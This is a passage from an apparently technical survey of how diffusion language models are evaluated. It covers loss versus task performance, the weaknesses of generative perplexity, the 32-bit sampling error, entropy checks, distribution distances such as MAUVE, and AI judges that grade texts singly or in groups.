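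This makes it less likely that diffusion itself weakens the link between loss and performance, although the study does not contradict Duo's result on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues tested no uniform-state models, and seven of their eight benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. Such tests depend on likelihoods, so they are closer to the loss than writing out a solution is. The study also left out three benchmarks on which the models' results were indistinguishable from chance or noise.

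Loss and task results agree less consistently when the changes to training are smaller. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares batch sizes, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. Task results were noisier than validation loss, but where they had a clear optimum, it was consistently near a batch size of 64, close to the optimum for loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares seven ways of altering training text with a baseline that leaves it unchanged. All seven raised average accuracy above the baseline's 41.0%, but their ranking by accuracy did not fully match their ranking by loss. The paper treats individual benchmark scores as too noisy to rank the methods finely.

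*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88 between validation loss and graded quality on customers' tasks, in comparisons that held the model, dataset and fine-tuning recipe fixed. The weakest of these is not much stronger than some of the correlations across tokenizers, so matching the models carefully does not always produce a strong correlation.

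Besides noise, a lower loss may not lead to better task results because models with similar losses may gain different amounts from further training. Validation loss measures only how well a model predicts before that training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Within each group, the models had the same design, size and amount of training data, and differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. A lower loss before fine-tuning usually went with better task results afterwards, but three of the groups included cases where it went with worse ones. The weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always the best choice for the final model.

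A lower loss is therefore good evidence of better task performance when models share their data, tokenizer and training method, their likelihoods are exact, and the gap is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Loss predicts average performance over many tasks more reliably than performance on a single task, and the prediction needs a direct check if the models will be fine-tuned. Large gaps can still be informative when tokenizers differ. Huang and colleagues found that bits per character tracks benchmark scores across released models, but those models also differ in size and training data, so the result offers little help in choosing between two similar models.

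Pynadath and colleagues recommend judging small diffusion models by the text they generate rather than by likelihood. They regard likelihood as a useful sign of what a large model can do after fine-tuning, but researchers rarely fine-tune experimental models the size of the smallest GPT-2. For these models, the generated text is the main thing left to evaluate.

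## What generative perplexity rewards

The usual way to score generated text is generative perplexity, the perplexity that a separate, fixed model gives it. The fixed model is the scorer. For validation perplexity, people write the text and the model under test supplies the probabilities. For generative perplexity, the model under test writes the text and the scorer supplies the probabilities. If a generator *G* writes texts *x* of *L* tokens and the scorer *R* gives each a probability *R*(*x*), then

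$$\mathrm{GenPPL}_R(G)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[-\ln R(x)\right]\right)$$

*Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (Fathi, Scholak and Noël, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The model being evaluated generates a batch of texts, GPT-2's tokenizer splits them into tokens, and GPT-2 Large predicts every token. Because the same tokenizer splits all the texts, models with different tokenizers get scores in the same unit.

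### Why diffusion researchers adopted it

Ideally, an evaluator would measure a diffusion model's log loss on human text, but the exact probability *G*(*x*) takes too much computation. Franca and Tong show how generative perplexity gets around this in two steps, where *P* is the distribution of human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\ln G(x)]\;\rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln P(x)]\;\rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)]$$

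The first arrow swaps the roles, so that the human distribution scores the model's text. Nobody can compute the human distribution either, so the second arrow replaces it with the scorer. This replacement does little harm if the scorer is a good model of human text. Swapping the roles does more harm, because it produces a different quantity however good the scorer is.

Generative perplexity has considerable practical advantages. Pynadath and colleagues point out that it only requires generating text and running the scorer over it once. This works for any kind of generator, including those whose likelihood bounds are not comparable. Unlike the standard bound for masked diffusion, the score also reflects how much text quality drops when a model fills in many tokens at once. GPT-2 Large is a natural scorer for models trained on OpenWebText, because OpenWebText is a public imitation of WebText,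 the private dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

### How less variety lowers the score

Generative perplexity splits into an entropy and a KL divergence in the same way as validation perplexity, with the generator in place of the source of human text and the scorer in place of the model:

$$\ln\mathrm{GenPPL}_R(G)=\frac{1}{L}\Big(H(G)+D(G\|R)\Big)$$

The first term is the generator's own entropy, which measures how varied its texts are. The second is its KL divergence to the scorer. In validation perplexity, the entropy term is that of the human text, so it is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, it differs between generators, so a score can fall either because the texts have become more like the scorer's or because they have become less varied.

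Pynadath and colleagues calculate that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, the score shrinks by a factor of *e*^δ. A fall of 0.1 nats per token would lower a score of 40 to 36.2 without bringing the generator any closer to the scorer.

The divergence term barely penalizes missing text, because it averages only over what the generator writes. Suppose a generator imitates the scorer perfectly, except that it never writes certain texts that together have half of the scorer's probability. Each remaining text becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per text, whatever the text's length. If the two halves have the same average loss under the scorer, the entropy falls by the same amount and the score does not change. Validation perplexity would be infinite if people ever wrote one of the missing texts.

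### The best score goes to a single text

Let *x*\* be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. No text has a lower loss than *x*\*, so no average over texts can be lower either:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)]\;\ge\;-\ln R(x^*)$$

The two sides are equal only if the generator produces nothing but *x*\*, or other texts that tie with it. Generative perplexity therefore gives its best possible score to a generator that produces the same text, *x*\*, every time.

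Suppose there are only three texts, each one token long, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column of the table shows each generator's validation perplexity if people write the texts in those same proportions:

| Generator's probabilities | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Generative perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.58 | 0.10 | 3.22 | 3.00 |
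| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (perfect imitation) | 1.49 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 2.43 | 3.07 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always the first text) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite |

Perfect imitation has the best validation perplexity but only the third-best generative perplexity. Always repeating the first text gives the best generative perplexity, even though its validation perplexity is the worst possible. Repetition adds 1 bit of divergence but removes 1.49 bits of entropy. Repeating the scorer's most likely text lowers generative perplexity whenever the scorer's texts are not all equally likely, because the loss on that text is then below the scorer's average loss.

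A lower score is therefore not always better. A generator that imitated human writing perfectly would get the same score as human writing, which Franca and Tong measured at 17.1 for OpenWebText with GPT-2 Large. A score below that cannot come from imitating human writing more closely.

Trained models can move toward always writing the same text. Franca and Tong increased the number of generation steps for two diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B. Both models' generative perplexities improved, but their texts as a group became less like real web text. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and each ELF-B text repeated more of its own tokens.

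### Repetition within a text

A generator can lower its generative perplexity by repeating itself within each text, even if every text is different. An autoregressive scorer predicts each token from the text before it. Because real documents often repeat names, phrases and quotations, a scorer trained on them learns that repeated passages may continue as they did before, so it gives the copy a high probability.

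Before diffusion models made generative perplexity popular, researchers knew that GPT-2 assigns higher probability to repeated text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) reported that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, even if its words are random.

Repetition can greatly lower generative perplexity. Suppose the scorer's average loss on a 64-token passage is 4 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 55. A generator writes the passage 16 times in a row to fill 1,024 tokens, and the scorer's average loss on the 15 repeats is 0.1 nats per token. The average over the whole text is 0.34 nats per token, so its perplexity is 1.4.

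Franca and Tong tested an extreme case with texts whose first half is random common words and whose second half is an exact copy of the first. These texts had a generative perplexity of 40.8, compared with 110.5 for the masked diffusion model MDLM. The low score comes from the copied half, which must have had a perplexity of about 9 or less, because no predictor could get the random half below about 180.

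Trained models can also produce this kind of text. *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that some masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity below 15 when they generated text in nearly 50,000 steps. SEDD scored better than the human-written web pages it was trained on, even though one of its samples includes the words "From the right lane from a lane lane lane with the lane".

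### Closeness to GPT-2 instead of people

Even without repetition, the score measures how closely the generator matches the scorer, and GPT-2 Large is only a rough model of human writing. Suppose people write the three texts in the example in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead. A generator that imitates people perfectly then scores 3.69, while one that copies the scorer's mistaken proportions scores 2.80.

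The same thing happens with individual words. Suppose a generator picks a rare but precise word to which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 1/2,000, where a vaguer word would have had 1/20. In a 20-token sentence, this choice raises the perplexity by 26% if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. An unusual name, a technical term or an original image can have the same effect.

On LM1B, a benchmark of news sentences, Franca and Tong found that real text scored 56.9 under GPT-2, while a fixed list of the 64 most common tokens, repeated to the required length, scored 29.4. The real text is hard to predict because LM1B shuffles its sentences, so one sentence offers little help with the next, and the texts in this test were only 128 tokens long. But a model that learned to write exactly like LM1B would also score 56.9, which is worse than the repeated list.

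Franca and Tong describe the score as using an autoregressive model in place of a human reader and likelihood in place of quality. Their data suggest that it still carries some information about trained models. Nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from 12 trained generators, and Franca and Tong turned 300 of these comparisons into ratings. Based on the published figures, the rank correlation between better generative perplexity and higher ratings is 0.66, almost the same as the 0.67 for the AI judge they recommend instead.

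The scores and ratings agree mostly where the differences between models are large. SEDD and MDLM had the worst scores and the lowest ratings, while Plaid and ELF-M were near the top on both. But CoBit-M, which had the best score of the 12, came ninth in the ratings. The 35-word texts are also too short to reveal much repetition within a text, and comparing texts in pairs cannot show that a generator keeps producing similar ones. Generative perplexity can therefore help detect badly broken sentences, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores.

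### The 32-bit sampling error

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that masked diffusion models could beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity with enough generation steps. Zheng and colleagues traced this apparent lead to a rounding problem in the code that sampled the tokens.

They first generated texts with SEDD, MDLM and an autoregressive model that had the same architecture and training data. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive one on generative perplexity at around 2,000 sampling steps. But their unigram entropy, the entropy of token frequencies within one text, was always lower than the autoregressive model's and kept falling as the steps increased. This fall was suspicious because extra steps should only make the sampling more accurate.

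The code drew tokens with the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to pick one option at random according to a list of probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on:

1. For each option *i*, draw a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into a bonus, *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ).
3. Pick the option with the highest total of ln πᵢ + *g*ᵢ.

With exact arithmetic, each option wins with its intended probability. A rare option starts far behind, so it needs a very large bonus to win. Such bonuses are possible because *u* can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the bonus grows without limit as *u* approaches 1.

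The common 32-bit format cannot store any number between 1 − 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.99999994) and 1, which caps the bonus at 16.64. Very rare options are therefore chosen less often than they should be. The 64-bit format raises the cap to 36.74, which makes the effect negligible.

The cap matters much more for masked diffusion than for autoregressive models. At each step, the diffusion sampler makes one draw for each masked position, choosing from all the tokens plus the option of leaving the mask in place. With 2,048 equal steps, a position has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled at the first step, so a token to which the network gives a probability of 1% has a probability of about 0.0005% in that draw.

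Zheng and colleagues derive an exact formula for the distorted probabilities. When one option has almost all the probability, as leaving the mask does here, the formula reduces to approximately

$$\pi'\approx\pi\,e^{-2^{-24}/\pi}$$

where π is a token's intended probability at that step and π′ its actual one. The table shows what share of its intended chance a token keeps at the first step:

| Network's probability for the token | Share kept, 2,048 steps | Share kept, 50,000 steps |
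|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 30% | almost none |

Likely tokens keep nearly all of their chance of being chosen, while unlikely ones lose most of theirs. This resembles lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens. More steps worsen the distortion because they divide each token's chance into smaller pieces. The distortion fades towards the end of generation, when few steps remain and each position has a much higher chance of being filled.

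The cap also changes the order in which the model fills positions. Where the network spreads its probability over many unlikely tokens, most of them can no longer be chosen, and the position tends to stay masked. The sampler therefore starts with positions where one token is much more likely than the others, which makes the text even less random.

An autoregressive model draws each token once, from undivided probabilities. Only tokens with a probability below about one in a million would lose more than 6% of their chance of being drawn, and they are too rare to matter. Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem with autoregressive models at 32-bit precision.

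### What happened after the correction

To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues changed only the code that drew the tokens. One version used 64-bit numbers but imposed the 32-bit cap on them. They generated eight texts with each version, in 2,048 steps:

| Sampling | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap | 28.64 | 5.12 |

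The averages are noisy because they come from only eight texts, but the pattern is clear. Adding the cap to 64-bit sampling brought back the low scores, so the cap caused them, rather than some other difference between the formats.

In their larger comparison with 64-bit sampling, the masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, and the autoregressive model was below 40. All of them now had similar unigram entropies, between 5.60 and 5.70 nats. The reported advantage of masked diffusion had disappeared, although the networks and their likelihood bounds, which are computed without generating text, had not changed.

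Zheng and colleagues also lowered the temperature on purpose, using correct sampling. This improved the diffusion models' scores and reduced their entropy, much as the error had. The autoregressive model still scored clearly better at the same entropy, so lower entropy alone does not explain its lead.

The correction removes the evidence that masked diffusion was ahead. It is weaker evidence that autoregressive models write better, because the scorer is also autoregressive and may favour text from similar models. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that text's natural left-to-right order suits autoregressive models.

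They also offer a sampler that avoids the problem at 32 bits. It picks one masked position at random, fills it from the network's undivided probabilities, and repeats. They prove that this is equivalent to running the original procedure with infinitely many steps. In their tests, the sampler was up to 20 times faster.

Fathi and colleagues repeated the comparison with published models and with their own hybrids, which train on a mixture of masks and random tokens:

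| Model | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| SEDD | 43.41 | 105.91 |
| MDLM | 43.88 | 108.88 |
| Hybrid, whole sequence | 39.53 | 89.05 |
| Hybrid, blocks of 256 tokens | 40.48 | 85.01 |
| Hybrid, sliding window of 256 tokens | 61.05 | 131.45 |
| Hybrid, blocks of 16 tokens | 76.12 | 121.99 |

The correction multiplies the scores by between 1.6 and 2.5, so an old 32-bit score can't be corrected with a fixed factor. It also changes the ranking: the whole-sequence hybrid scores best at 32 bits, the hybrid with blocks of 256 scores best at 64, and the last two rows swap places. In the full table from Fathi and colleagues, only two of the six hybrids beat both SEDD and MDLM, although they write that their models consistently beat the other diffusion models at either precision.

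### How practice has changed

Researchers now often sample at 64 bits and report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) does both, citing Zheng and colleagues for the use of 64 bits. It plots the two measures against each other for 32 to 1,024 generation steps. One baseline, a uniform-state diffusion model, reaches low perplexity at noticeably lower entropy, which a table of perplexities alone would have hidden. Franca and Tong recommend that every paper state its sampling precision.

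*Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) takes its baselines from the corrected results, which are about 36 for an autoregressive model, 106 for SEDD and 103 for MDLM. One version of its model scores 38.7 when generating one token at a time, 62% lower than MDLM. That score would have been only 12% lower than the 32-bit figure of 43.88 that Fathi and colleagues obtained for MDLM, so an old baseline can hide an improvement as well as create the appearance of one.

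Karami and Ghodsi report an entropy of about 8 beside each score, while most other papers report values between 5 and 6. The difference is probably just in the units, since 5.6 nats equal 8.1 bits.

Scores from different papers are not interchangeable, even when sampling is correct. Zekri and colleagues report an autoregressive baseline with a score of 56.82 at an entropy of 5.60 nats. Karami and Ghodsi quote one with a score of about 36 at nearly the same entropy, although both models are small and were trained on OpenWebText. A new diffusion model with a score of 45 would therefore look better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

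## Checks and alternatives for comparing generated text

Researchers usually guard against repetitive text by reporting unigram entropy beside generative perplexity. If *p̂*(*w*) is the share of a text's tokens that are *w*, the text's unigram entropy is

$$H_{\text{uni}}=-\sum_{w}\hat p(w)\ln\hat p(w)$$

and the reported figure is the average over all the generated texts. A text that loops a ten-token phrase has an entropy of at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats. Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean of 5.43 nats on OpenWebText's validation set, the same as an even spread over about 228 tokens. Half of the texts fell between 5.37 and 5.55.

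The check therefore detects severe looping, but it is much less useful for ranking models whose entropies are all normal or for identifying a model that writes the same text every time.

### Rankings that depend on the temperature

Lowering a model's temperature makes its text more predictable and less varied, so it usually lowers both scores. Pynadath and colleagues compared MDLM, Duo and their own model CANDI, which mixes discrete and continuous noise, at three combinations of temperatures. These are the unigram entropies with 128 generation steps:

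| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.53 (temperature 0.925) | 5.42 (1.0) | 5.27 (0.875) |
| Second | 5.67 (1.0) | 5.28 (0.9) | 5.45 (0.925) |
| Third | 5.33 (0.9) | 5.53 (1.0) | 5.57 (0.95) |

Each model has the lowest entropy in one row, and the ranking by generative perplexity changed from one combination to the next. None of the entropies in the table would look unusual to a reader. A paper could report any of the three rankings with correct figures for both generative perplexity and entropy.

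The paper describes the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other. That is roughly right for 128 steps, but with 8 steps the second combination gave entropies of 5.89 for MDLM and 5.07 for Duo, a gap of 0.82 nats. Even 0.3 nats is a large difference, since a fall of that size in a generator's true entropy per token can by itself lower generative perplexity from 40 to 29.6.

### Comparing whole curves

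Generative perplexity and entropy can rank two models only if one model has both the lower perplexity and the higher entropy. A model with lower perplexity and lower entropy may be closer to the scorer or may just produce less varied text.

Pynadath and colleagues therefore recommend running each model at many temperatures and plotting the perplexity and entropy pairs as a curve, which they call a generative frontier. The evaluator then compares the curves at equal entropy or equal perplexity. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the generator's entropy, so the model with the lower perplexity at equal entropy, or the higher entropy at equal perplexity, has the lower divergence.

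One model need not be best at every point on the curves. At an entropy of 5.43, typical of real text, Duo had the lowest generative perplexity of the three models. At a perplexity of about 17.5, close to that of real text, CANDI had the highest entropy. The contradictory rankings from the temperature experiment correspond to different points on the same three curves.

The method rests on three assumptions:

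- The scorer is a good stand-in for the source of real text.
- Generative perplexity ranks models in the same order as their cross-entropy with the scorer.
- Unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as their true entropy over whole texts.

GPT-2 Large is a rough but reasonable stand-in for OpenWebText. The second assumption holds almost by definition if the evaluator generates enough text. The third is the weakest, because unigram entropy is on the wrong scale. Real OpenWebText has a log loss of 2.84 nats per token under GPT-2 Large and a unigram entropy of 5.48, so subtracting the entropy from the loss would give a negative divergence, which is impossible. The method needs only the order of the entropies to be right, but that can be wrong too.

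To defend the assumption, Pynadath and colleagues treat unigram entropy as an approximation to the average entropy at each position across texts, and note that the true entropy cannot exceed the sum of those position entropies. But lowering that sum need not lower the true entropy, which may already be far below it. The approximation also fails completely for a model that always writes the same article with a varied vocabulary, because its unigram entropy is high but the entropy at every position is zero.

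### Why two or three texts are enough

Generative perplexity and unigram entropy are both averages of scores computed on individual texts. Two proofs from 2026 show that a generator needs little variety to do well on such averages.

Suppose a model writes many different texts, all of the same length, with an average log loss of 3.0 nats per token under the scorer and an average unigram entropy of 5.4. Its generative perplexity is 20.1. Now take three fixed texts:

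| Text | Log loss per token | Unigram entropy | Share needed to match the model | Share needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 5.2 | 50% | 67% |
| Second | 2.0 | 5.8 | 25% | 33% |
| Third | 6.4 | 5.4 | 25% | 0% |

A generator that prints the three texts in the proportions 50, 25 and 25 has exactly the same entropy and generative perplexity as the model. One that prints only the first two texts, in the proportions shown in the last column, has the same entropy of 5.4 but a lower generative perplexity of 6.5.

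In the general argument, each possible text is a point whose coordinates are its log loss and its entropy. A generator's averages for these two scores give a point inside the polygon that encloses all the texts. Any point in a polygon also lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, so a generator that produces only three texts, in the right proportions, can match both averages. Jiang and colleagues prove this version for texts of equal length. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) consider only the best possible trade-offs between the two scores. These lie on the polygon's edges, and each edge has two ends, so two texts are enough. Generating more samples does not help, because it only measures the same two averages more accurately.

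Copies of a single real passage can score better than a varied set of real texts on both generative perplexity and entropy. Jiang and colleagues took 512 OpenWebText passages, picked the most predictable of those with above-average entropy, and copied it 512 times. The copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735, compared with 15.14 and 5.443 for the original passages.

Opposite failures can also cancel out in average entropy. Jiang and colleagues mixed 205 texts that repeated themselves with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages. The repetitive texts had too little entropy and the stitched ones too much, so the mean entropy was 5.437, almost the same as for real text, while the generative perplexity was 25% better.

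### Four generators without a trained model

Franca and Tong tested how well a generator could score with no training at all. They built four from counts of common tokens and phrases in the training text, and none of them consults the scorer:

- **Random common words** draws every token independently from the 64 most common, in proportion to their frequency.
- **Copied half** draws the first half of a text in the same way from the 5,000 most common tokens, then repeats it.
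- **Fixed cycle** lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again at the end of the list.
- **Phrase bank** strings together five-token phrases drawn from the 5,000 most common.

The fixed cycle begins ", the. to of and a in" and is the same every time. The table compares the four with real text and two trained diffusion models. The last column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences texts from the same source share. Identical texts score 1.

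| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 |
| Fixed cycle | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Copied half | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 |
| Random common words | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 |

The fixed cycle has a higher entropy than every trained model in the study and a better generative perplexity than all of them except CoBit-M, which scored 19.3. GPT-2 cannot predict the list the first time through, but a 1,024-token text goes through it about two and a half times, and GPT-2 can predict the repeats.

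Franca and Tong describe all four generators as having non-degenerate entropy. On OpenWebText, however, an evaluator who checked entropy would reject the phrase bank and the random words, and might also reject the fixed cycle because its entropy is unusually high. Shorter lists bring the cycle's entropy into the range of the trained models, 5.18 to 5.64. Fixed cycles in that range scored between 4.73 and 7.14, so they would lie far below every trained model on a plot of matched-entropy curves.

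One possible fix uses the entropy at each position across texts, which is zero for the fixed cycle. Dividing generative perplexity by *e* to the power *H*ₚₒₛ, the average of these position entropies, removes the reward for writing the same text every time, but it rewards copying within a text. When the second half of a text repeats the first, each position still varies as much across texts, although the whole text has only half the entropy. The copied-half generator gets a better adjusted score than any trained diffusion model in the study. Franca and Tong therefore suggest reporting position entropy as a separate warning sign.

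### Distances between collections of texts

A score that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones can detect missing variety. The evaluator turns each text into numbers, called its representation, then measures how much the distributions of representations differ between the two collections.

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, normally represents each text by the internal state of GPT-2 Large. It clusters the real and generated texts together, then compares how the two collections are distributed across the clusters. Scores range from near 0, when the distributions hardly overlap, to near 1, when they are similar.

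Energy distance works with the distances between pairs of texts. If *X* and *X′* are the representations of two real texts and *Y* and *Y′* those of two generated ones, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Suppose the only feature is the number of people a text names. Half of the real texts name one person and half name three, while a generator always names two. Both average two, but the energy distance is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 because the generated texts do not vary in this feature. A generator that matched the real proportions would get 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Franca and Tong used hand-built features that describe a text's names and coherence.

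They also introduced the Jeffreys coding divergence, a measure that needs no neural network. It fits one compression program to 512 real texts and another to 512 generated ones, then compresses fresh texts from both sources with both programs. On real text, the program fitted to ELF-M's output used 0.181 more bits per byte than the program fitted to real text. On ELF-M's output, the program fitted to real text used only 0.050 more bits per byte than the one fitted to that output. By this measure, ELF-M's texts look realistic but leave out some of the variety of human writing. The divergence is the average of the two differences.

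All four training-free generators had MAUVE scores of 0.010 or less, while the trained models' scores ranged from 0.307 to 0.925. The other measures separated the two groups less clearly. For example, the copied-half generator had a coding divergence of 0.479, barely worse than CoBit-M's 0.456. The compression programs use at most two and a half bytes of preceding text, so they cannot detect that the second half repeats the first.

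Every distance is blind to whatever its representation leaves out. Jiang and colleagues edited collections of real 128-token passages and measured the effect:

| Change to the texts | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.96 | 0.960 |
| 256 of the texts, each used twice | 25.94 | 0.887 |
| 64 of the texts, each used eight times | 25.69 | 0.057 |
| 13 tokens in the middle of each text replaced from another text | 44.25 | 0.958 |
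| Each text cut into four blocks and reordered | 49.65 | 0.954 |
| Every space doubled | 14.31 | 0.073 |

MAUVE detected the loss of variety that generative perplexity missed. But its score barely changed when a text broke off mid-thought, which generative perplexity detected easily. Doubling the spaces, which would hardly bother a reader, lowered the MAUVE score drastically. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, replacing one with the other would only change which failures go undetected.

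Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), a distance that uses GPT-2 Large's internal states, including those from the middle of a text. KTD is almost zero between two sets of real texts and 1.02 for one passage copied 1,024 times. However, the mixture of repetitive and stitched texts scores only 0.029, close to the 0.026 scored by RePlaid, the best trained diffusion model in the paper. Text that no reader would accept can therefore still have a low KTD. Rare failures also barely change KTD, because it grows with the square of their share of the output. If 1% of a model's otherwise perfect output is garbage, KTD rises by at most 0.0002.

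The choice of neural network used to represent texts affects rankings more than the choice of distance formula. Franca and Tong calculated four distances with each of five networks. With the network fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 or higher, but switching the network could move ELF-M from second to ninth. The number of texts also affects rankings. When Franca and Tong calculated MAUVE from 1,024 texts instead of 128, every trained model's score fell, and Duo dropped from fourth to eighth. MAUVE scores from different papers, like generative perplexities, are therefore not interchangeable.

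### How the trained models rank

Franca and Tong ranked 12 trained models on six distances, including MAUVE, energy distance and the coding divergence. The table lists the models from best to worst generative perplexity. The third column shows each model's average rank on the six distances, and the last two show ratings from pairwise comparisons. Higher ratings are better. All the models except the autoregressive one use diffusion or a closely related method.

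| Model | Generative perplexity | Average rank on distances | Rating by Nemotron | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 12.0 | 1,691 | 1,459 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 4.0 | 2,026 | 1,594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.7 | 1,817 | 1,628 |
| Autoregressive | 35.3 | 2.6 | 1,681 | 1,511 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 5.2 | 1,527 | 1,552 |
| FMLM | 45.1 | 11.5 | 1,565 | 1,470 |
| SDTT teacher | 54.4 | 8.3 | 1,548 | 1,528 |
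| FLM | 62.8 | 10.2 | 1,495 | 1,502 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 2.8 | 1,513 | 1,495 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 6.0 | 1,447 | 1,451 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.3 | 1,477 | 1,349 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.1 | 1,505 | 1,406 |

Ranking the models by their average on the distances instead of by generative perplexity moves CoBit-M from first place to last and RePlaid from ninth to second. CoBit-M's unigram entropy of 5.39 is ordinary, but its Self-BLEU of 0.545 is more than ten times that of real text. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and the average on the distances is about −0.13, so either ranking is almost useless for predicting the other.

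On the news sentences of LM1B, RDLM had by far the worst generative perplexity, at 319.9, but the best coding divergence and the third-best average rank. The distances also rank the generators differently. On each dataset, four different generators came first on at least one distance, and an average rank hides these differences.

The distances agree only weakly with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.20. MDLM and SEDD, which people rated lowest, rank fourth and sixth on the distances. Both measurements may still be sound, because people judged only how well short openings read, while the distances compare whole collections and reward variety. The ratings are also noisy, with only 41 to 49 comparisons per source. People rated both ELF-M and Plaid above real text, which had a rating of 1,555.

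### Judges that read one text at a time

The Nemotron column comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which compared pairs of complete texts without source labels. Franca and Tong gave the same pairs to three other AI judges, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3, and showed each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the text that came first. Three of the four judges rated every training-free generator below every trained model. Nemotron gave the fixed cycle its lowest rating, 679 points. MiniMax-M3 was the exception because it picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually rating both texts bad. Nemotron picked no winner in 22%.

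An AI judge therefore has an advantage over generative perplexity because it rejects word lists to which GPT-2 assigns high likelihood. The advantage is much smaller for ordinary models. Among the 12 trained models, generative perplexity and Nemotron's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.90 and agree with human judgments about equally well. Adding the training-free generators lowers the correlation to 0.46.

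AI judges that grade single texts share one of generative perplexity's main weaknesses, which is that a generator gets the best possible score by always writing the text the judge rates highest. The same is true of human judges and of comparisons against a fixed set of opponents. Nemotron rejected the fixed cycle because it is gibberish, not because it never changes. A generator that repeated one excellent article would get an excellent rating. CoBit-M came third even though its texts overlap heavily.

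### Judging texts in groups

A judge can notice repetition between texts only by seeing several together. Amin and colleagues built GroupEval for this purpose. An AI judge reads eight texts from one generator, scores each for quality, and sorts the usable ones into sets with meaningfully different content. Changing only the names in a template does not count as different. If *V* of the *n* texts are usable and a share *p*ₖ of them falls into set *k*, the diversity score is

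$$10\times\frac{V}{n}\times\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

Eight usable texts score 10 for variety if they cover eight subjects and 0 if they all cover the same one. If they divide evenly between two subjects, they score 10 × ln 2 / ln 8 = 3.3, which is the highest score possible for a generator that produces only two different texts. Quality is scored separately out of 10, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other.

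Amin and colleagues first compared two ways of sampling from the same public MDLM network. The standard way uses a temperature of 1 and 64-bit numbers. The other uses a temperature of 0.9 and deliberately brings back the 32-bit error, which makes rare tokens rarer still. They generated 128 texts for each combination:

| Steps and sampling | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Quality | Diversity |
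|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, standard | 357.6 | 5.79 | 3.85 | 6.00 |
| 16, sharpened | 102.2 | 5.35 | 4.36 | 7.57 |
| 256, standard | 115.5 | 5.66 | 4.92 | 8.67 |
| 256, sharpened | 28.1 | 5.13 | 5.99 | 9.02 |

Unigram entropy fell, but the texts became more varied in content. Part of this gain in diversity came from fewer unusable texts, but at 16 steps the effective number of subjects among the usable ones also rose, from 4.7 to 5.7 per group. Five AI judges all preferred the sharpened sampler's texts for quality at every step count, though some differences were within the margin of error. Unigram entropy can therefore mislead in both directions, staying high when a model writes only one text or falling when its output becomes more varied in substance.

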